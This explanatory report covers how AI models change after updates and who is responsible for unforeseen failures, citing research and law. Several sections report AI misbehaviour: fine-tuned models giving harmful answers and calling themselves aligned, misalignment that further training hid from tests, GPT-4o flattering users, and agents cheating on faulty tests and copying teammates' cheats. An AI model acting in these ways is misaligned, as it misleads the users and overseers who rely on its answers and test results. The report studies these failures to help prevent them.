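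Developers can discourage new errors by adding a training penalty that applies only to the new model's errors on cases the old model got right. In these experiments, a moderate penalty improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but a strong one reduced performance more.

Updating a language model can also make it fail on tasks it used to solve. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved between 43 and 125, and each updated model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

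Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the new model's low confidence predicted the broken answers well (AUC 0.82–0.85), but only among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. A company rarely knows which live questions the old model answered correctly, and without this information the AUC fell to 0.59–0.63. Sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model corrected some answers but made others wrong. Only one of the three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain.

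### Fine-tuning that spreads

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change its behavior on unrelated tasks, so a developer who tests it only on the intended task may miss failures. In 2025 Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. They called this emergent misalignment.

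*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how the effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned from the implied intent as well as the code. A common explanation is that training on harmful answers strengthens internal features for malicious characters, which the model had already learned from ordinary text.

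After such fine-tuning, a developer can't rely on earlier tests or explanations, even for subjects that the new data didn't cover. Repeating the tests may not be enough. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports experiments by Dubiński and co-authors in which further training on harmless data hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training data.

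In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that separated misaligned models from aligned ones. In some cases, they could use it to detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before any appeared in the model's sampled answers. They propose using such features to monitor training.

Interventions suggest that such features help cause the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) changed single features in four openly available models. Turning features up made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and changing features in misaligned models returned the rate almost to normal. Removing a small group of directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7%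 to zero in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

But researchers found the toxic persona feature by comparing models they already knew were misaligned with models that were not. Developers can use it to detect the same failure if it happens again, which is easier than detecting a kind that nobody has seen. Asking a model whether it is aligned is less dependable. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some of their fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

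### Learning from users' approval

Developers also train models on feedback from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on 27 April by changing the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

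OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of why an update made its model flatter users more. Training rewarded replies using several signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

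None of the checks before release stopped the update:

- The automatic tests mostly gave good results, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Flattery was not on their list of things to check, and some were more worried about tone and style.

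OpenAI released the update because it gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' doubts. The trial was a poor test of those doubts because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for getting those ratings, so the model could do well in the trial by flattering users more.

OpenAI says it has since added tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when user trials go well.

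### Memory, context and other agents

A model's behaviour can change while its parameters stay fixed, because its output also depends on stored memories, retrieved documents and earlier messages. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made its flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was common. A test that starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss such cases. To explain an answer later, a developer needs a copy of the model's context at the time.

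The program that supplies a model's context can change too. Many chatbots use a search program, or retriever, to find documents before they answer. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures what happens when a company replaces only the retriever, and cites earlier evidence that a retriever can improve on average while doing worse on some queries. Even emergent misalignment may not require fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that produced it by putting narrow examples in the prompt.

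When AI agents work in teams, each agent's context includes the others' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one visible test that was wrong and that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

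In other experiments, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer had judged the submissions and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat (34%) still cheated. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, but they also see a working method in the code.

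The habit depended heavily on context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On the second problem, only the planted agent cheated.

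A test of one agent can therefore be accurate and still badly mislead a company that deploys a team. Suppose each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating on its own. On average, about one would cheat, with a 69% chance that at least one does. If an automatic check accepts a cheater's work and the other 15 agents see it, Vaid's figure of 94% implies that about 14 of them will cheat in the next round.

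This calculation doesn't apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The tasks were all programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. How often a first cheat occurs in ordinary use is unknown. Still, the experiments give developers a good reason to test agents in the groups they will work in, with the same shared files and acceptance rules.

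### A world that shifts or reacts

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to increase their savings by £2,000. The applicant puts aside that amount over a year, but higher rent takes £1,500 from their savings during the same period, so they are still short. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated such trends while keeping the classifier fixed. The stronger the trend, the more often advice failed, even when it came from methods designed to be robust. De Toni and colleagues propose calculating what the applicant will need on the date they expect to reapply. This works better in their simulations, but it depends on a good forecast of the trend.

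Some of the change may come from the model's own decisions. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and co-authors named this performative prediction. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, and the higher payments may cause more borrowers to default. Suppose the default rate in one group is

actual rate = 5% + ½ × predicted rate

If the lender predicts a 5% default rate, 7.5% of the group will default. The lender retrains on these results and predicts 7.5%, and this time 8.75% default. The next rounds give about 9.4% and 9.7%, and the rate settles at 10%. At that point the prediction is correct and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and co-authors call this performative stability.

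They proved that repeated retraining settles in this way if the data react weakly enough to the model. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model's parameters, γ measures how sharply the training error curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change. In the lending example, with squared error, ε is ½ and γ/β is 1. If each extra point of predicted risk caused 1.2 extra points of defaults, each retraining would push the rate up further.

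The first prediction of 5% might have been perfectly accurate on old loans, since those borrowers paid interest set under a different model. Its error would appear only after the lender began to use it. Explanations also become awkward, because at the stable point the lender could correctly tell an applicant that 10% of similar borrowers default, even though its own pricing causes half of those defaults. A real lender would also struggle to measure the effect of its pricing, because the rest of the economy changes too.

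Explanations can also change how people behave. If a lender tells applicants that closing unused credit cards would improve their chances of approval, many will close them, including some who are no more likely to repay than before. The number of cards then becomes a worse guide to risk, and the next retraining may remove the benefit of closing them. Advice to pay off debt should stay useful longer if having less debt makes people more likely to repay.

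### Keeping tests and explanations up to date

Drift detection compares recent data with the data from testing. Banks often use the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now (a) with the share at testing (e):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Suppose half of applicants scored above 600 when the lender tested its model and only 30% do now. The population stability index is (0.3 − 0.5) × ln 0.6 + (0.7 − 0.5) × ln 1.4, or about 0.17. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 warrants investigation.

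This kind of monitoring can detect real changes. In 2019 Stephan Rabanser and co-authors added known shifts to image datasets and found that comparing a classifier's outputs before and after was among the best ways to detect them. But a detector can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, or miss a real one. If similar people apply for loans but have become less likely to repay, the lender will learn this only when loans go bad. Hospitals sometimes find out faster. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the alert began to misfire, as Samuel Finlayson and co-authors described in 2021.

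Versioned records, which keep each old model with the data it received, let a lender explain decisions made before retraining. For a language model, the record also needs the instructions, memories, retrieved documents and random settings. The lender can also check an update by running old inputs through the new model and looking at every decision that changed. OpenAI could withdraw its update within about a day because it still had the previous version, though this could not undo the effects of advice users had already followed.

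In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small share of users first. This limits the harm from a fault, and real use can reveal problems that stay hidden when a model detects a test. Real use also produces far more data than most test sets, so rarer failures can appear. Someone still has to recognise these failures, and OpenAI's trial with users shows that a staged release can fail when its measure of success rewards the fault. The company has since said it plans to let volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.

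The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal system for medical software. The maker of a medical device normally needs new clearance for a significant change, which discourages frequent retraining. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. According to final guidance from December 2024, a plan for AI software should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release each update, and assess the benefits and risks. The maker can then introduce those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

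For example, a company might plan to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fresh evaluation set. The set should be fresh because a company that tries many versions on the same images may choose one that scored well by chance. A new version could meet the 95% target and still miss cases that the old one detected (negative flips), so a careful plan would also limit the number of these.

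The system is too new for there to be good evidence on whether devices with such plans fail less often than others. Its main advantage is that the maker must commit to a standard before seeing the results, which would have made it harder to set aside a warning like the one from OpenAI's testers. But a plan can cover only changes the maker intends to make. A shift in the patients needs monitoring, and if the fix falls outside the plan, the maker may have to apply again.

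## Who should anticipate failures, and who answers for those nobody foresaw?

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle to show that responsibility normally follows control. People blame whoever lit the candle if it burns down a house during ordinary use, but they blame the manufacturer if it explodes. A machine's manual specifies what the machine will do, so its operators can foresee the results of using it and must answer for them. The manufacturer answers for whatever the machine does outside its specification.

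Matthias argues that a machine that keeps learning in use can escape the control of both its manufacturer and its operator. Suppose an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody in the building gave an instruction that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. The delay was not an ordinary defect either, since anything that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks the gap remains even if the manufacturer might know that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance, because that does not settle who is responsible when one of them fails.

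### Is opacity an excuse?

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, places responsibility in the decision to use the system. A company that deploys a model must believe it is good enough for the job, and outsiders can ask for its reasons. If the company has none, it chose to use the model without finding out whether it was good enough, which Kroll calls malpractice. The company must test the model under real conditions and keep measuring it as they change, which it can do without explaining every decision. Kroll objects that calling a system's effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors have to meet a standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome either.

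Suppose a hospital uses an opaque model to decide which pneumonia patients can safely go home. In testing, the model rated 3,000 patients as low-risk and none of them died. The hospital then sends 20,000 such patients home, and a man with a rare combination of illnesses dies. The hospital knew the model might make this kind of mistake, but could not have known it would misjudge this particular man.

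On Matthias's view, blaming anyone for this death would be unfair. Kroll would ask whether the hospital had tested the model on patients like its own and followed up those it sent home. If not, the hospital would be to blame even though nobody could have predicted this death. That seems right, and Matthias partly agrees, conceding in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings.

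Kroll's argument is less helpful if the hospital did everything it should have. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a death rate of 0.1%, or 20 deaths among the 20,000 patients. Kroll points out that aircraft are also complex, yet come with strong safety guarantees. But aircraft engineers rely heavily on a design they understand, because testing alone cannot demonstrate such low failure rates. A careful hospital could therefore have deaths without any malpractice. The man's family would have nobody to blame, though someone could still owe them compensation.

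### What negligence law asks

Negligence law makes people pay for harm that they could have avoided by taking reasonable care. Nobody can guard against something they have no way of foreseeing, so the law depends heavily on foreseeability. In the United States, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the link between breach and injury was close enough. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that courts consider foreseeability when they assess the duty, the breach and the closeness of the link.

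To decide whether there was a breach, a court weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost of preventing it. In a 1947 case, Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second doctor's check costs $200 per patient and would prevent a death for which a court would award $10 million. The check is worth its cost if the risk is above one in 50,000. The hospital's 3,000 tests can't show which side of that line the risk is on. It would need 150,000 tests without a death to show that the risk was lower.

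Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, points out that courts ask whether the kind of harm, the specific risk and the victim were foreseeable. All three were foreseeable in the hospital's case, because wrong advice about treatment is an obvious risk to patients. But the doctor can't tell which recommendation is wrong. Unlike a driver who can see that a car is about to hit something, a doctor who looks at a predicted risk of 2% may have no way of knowing that it should be 20%, however careful they are.

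If using the model was reasonable, a court has to hold the doctor liable for all such errors or for none. Selbst expects courts to choose none, so injured patients would regularly lose their cases. He thinks negligence law may need help from legislation that requires interpretable and transparent models.

Abungu is more concerned with claims against developers of autonomous AI agents. A judge first decides whether the developer owed any duty, and at that stage most American courts look closely at the particular injury. Most don't require the exact injury to be foreseeable when they later assess breach. A developer could therefore win at the duty stage by describing the failure narrowly, as an unprecedented chain of events inside the agent. Abungu wants judges to ask instead whether agents can foreseeably injure people by malfunctioning, pursuing the wrong goals or being open to misuse. Some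 states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have already dropped foreseeability from the question of duty.

Abungu's justification, which is close to Kroll's, is that developers who choose accuracy over interpretability should not benefit in court from the resulting opacity. For language and images, developers may have no equally good interpretable model, but they still decide whether to release the opaque one. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) suggests that courts also ask whether unpredictable behaviour could do serious harm in the intended use, and whether a person could override the model.

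### Liability without fault

A legislature can also make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, whether or not the manufacturers were careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for software. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the previous rules still apply to earlier ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

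The directive also eases the burden of proof when a product is opaque. A claimant normally has to prove the defect and its link to the damage. If technical complexity makes that excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume the defect or link, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. The court must also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after release if the cause was a software update under its control.

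Manufacturers keep one defence that matters a great deal for opaque models. They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It is unclear how courts will apply this to the man with the rare combination of illnesses. Anyone could have found the defect by entering his details and seeing the prediction, but no known method would have led a tester to try that combination. The answer may also depend on the country. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will exclude the defence and Germany will mostly keep it. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law.

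These liability rules do not cover a refused loan. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover money lost through an AI agent's mistakes. Selbst notes that American tort law does not regulate lending. A lender's duties come mainly from credit, discrimination and data-protection law, and the GDPR lets people claim compensation for breaches of its rules.

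The European Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. EU lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Hyperdimensional's *How should AI liability work* explains that the United States has no general statute that makes software developers liable or shields them, so ordinary tort law applies. Abungu notes that courts seem increasingly willing to treat AI systems as products. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries caused by large general-purpose models.

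### Looking for failures in advance

Liability gives companies a reason to look for failures, and they can use several procedures to do so. The first is an algorithmic impact assessment, ideally done before anyone builds the system. Canada's federal government requires one for its own automated decisions. The department responsible answers a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. Its answers add up to a risk score, which good answers about safeguards can reduce by 15%. The score places the system on one of four levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The department then publishes the assessment. Kroll values such assessments because they bring in people who may foresee effects that programmers miss.

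An internal audit examines the system itself. Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, divide it into five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors review what the system is for, whom it could harm and which principles it should meet.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built which part, interview the engineers and start a list of possible failures.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather records of the data, the model and its intended uses. If some are missing, they can ask the engineers to write them.
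4. **Testing.** They try to trigger the failures on the list, starting with the most important, and rate each by likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. A file of all the documents lets others reconstruct the main decisions later.

Raji and colleagues try this audit on two invented projects. A photo booth that waits for a smile excludes some autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for photographs is less common. Its developers can add more varied training data and leave the smile feature off unless customers switch it on. A tool that screens families for child abuse could break up a family by mistake or miss a child in danger, and the audit might lead the company to cancel the project.

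The list of failures comes from an older engineering method, failure modes and effects analysis. For each possible failure, engineers write down its cause, its effect, how bad and how likely it is, and how they would notice it. In many industries they score the last three from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A lender with an opaque model might produce this table:

| Cause | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Means of detection |
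|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment recorded by mistake | Refusal of a good borrower | Medium | 1 in 200 files, from a sample | Compare files with the original records |
| Model treats months without salary as a risk | Refusal of teachers paid ten months a year | High | 2% of applicants have such pay | Fill in the missing months and rerun |
| House moves act as a proxy for ethnicity | Discrimination | High | *Blank* | Compare refusals between groups, if the lender has the data |
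| Model overreacts to an economic shock | Too many refusals | Medium | *Blank* | Track approvals and scores |
| *Blank* | Wrong decisions about some unknown kind of applicant | *Blank* | *Blank* | *Blank* |

The blanks have different causes. A lender that doesn't record its applicants' ethnicity would have the third row's problem with any model. Nobody knows how likely the next economic shock is, but a lender could at least calculate how a weighted sum would respond to one. Opacity leaves only the last row almost empty. With a weighted sum, the lender could read every weight and ask what harm it might do, whereas with an opaque model, even the row about teachers is there only because someone thought of them.

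Testing gives the lender an overall error rate, but the lender can't use that rate to fill in the missing likelihoods because it can't divide the errors among causes it hasn't identified. If someone enters a low number for an unknown likelihood, multiplying the scores puts the least understood failure at the bottom of the list.

A safety case, which Kroll calls an assurance case, is a written argument meant to convince a sceptical expert. The hospital would start with a claim, such as that at most one in 1,000 of the patients its model sends home die. It would break this into smaller claims, for example that the test patients resemble future ones and that staff follow up everyone who goes home, and attach evidence to each. It would also look for anything that could defeat the argument, and revise the case whenever the model changes. A reviewer could then see which claims have weak support.

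Incident reporting covers failures that these safeguards miss. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two in the most widespread cases. They must then investigate and correct the fault. Until they inform the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause, so a lender could not retrain its model without reporting the incident first. It is unclear whether this duty, like the Act's right to an explanation, covers any lending model before December 2027.

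### One error or a systemic fault?

Reports of failures often arrive one at a time, and an investigator has to decide whether they belong to a pattern. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica looked for a pattern in the failures of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. It obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police had arrested them again within two years.

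| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest within two years | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, COMPAS had rated as medium or high risk | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Share of all medium and high ratings followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

A single person with a high rating and no new arrest would have proved little, because about four in ten people with medium or high ratings had no new arrest. But the difference between the groups is 21 percentage points, more than 13 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

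The next step is to find the cause. Changing a defendant's race and rerunning the score would not have helped, because race was not an input. Kroll notes that the gap follows from different arrest rates together with a design requirement that a score mean the same risk for everyone. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those the model flags as high risk are arrested again, and the model flags 60% of all those arrested again. If 500 people in the first group are arrested again, the model correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of those not arrested again. If 300 people in the second group are arrested again, it correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 120, which is 17% of those not arrested again.

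The fault was therefore systemic, but unlike a programming error, it could not be fixed without giving up another kind of equality, so someone has to decide which kind matters more. The data may also be misleading, since an arrest is not proof of a crime and police may watch some groups more closely. Still, anyone with the scores and arrest records could have found the gap without knowing how COMPAS worked. Someone investigating a lender would find this harder, because refused applicants have no repayment record.

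### Do audits find faults, or produce paperwork?

Outside audits have found some faults. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for recognising gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the next year, all three companies had released new versions, and errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Two companies that were not in the first audit had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. This suggests that publicity helped, although the companies may have differed in other ways.

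Companies rarely publish internal audits, so there is much less public evidence about them. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests and that an audit can turn into reputation management. They point out that industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals use internal audits to control risks, as one check among several.

A law requiring audits doesn't guarantee that they happen. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and co-authors checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. In December 2025 the state's comptroller reported that the city agency had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, where state auditors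 found at least 17 possible cases.

Even a detailed document can miss the danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for it. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that this document had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. It also found that the people involved had treated the work as a paperwork exercise and had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. When the manufacturer presented the work as finished, more than 40% of the hazards it had listed were still open.
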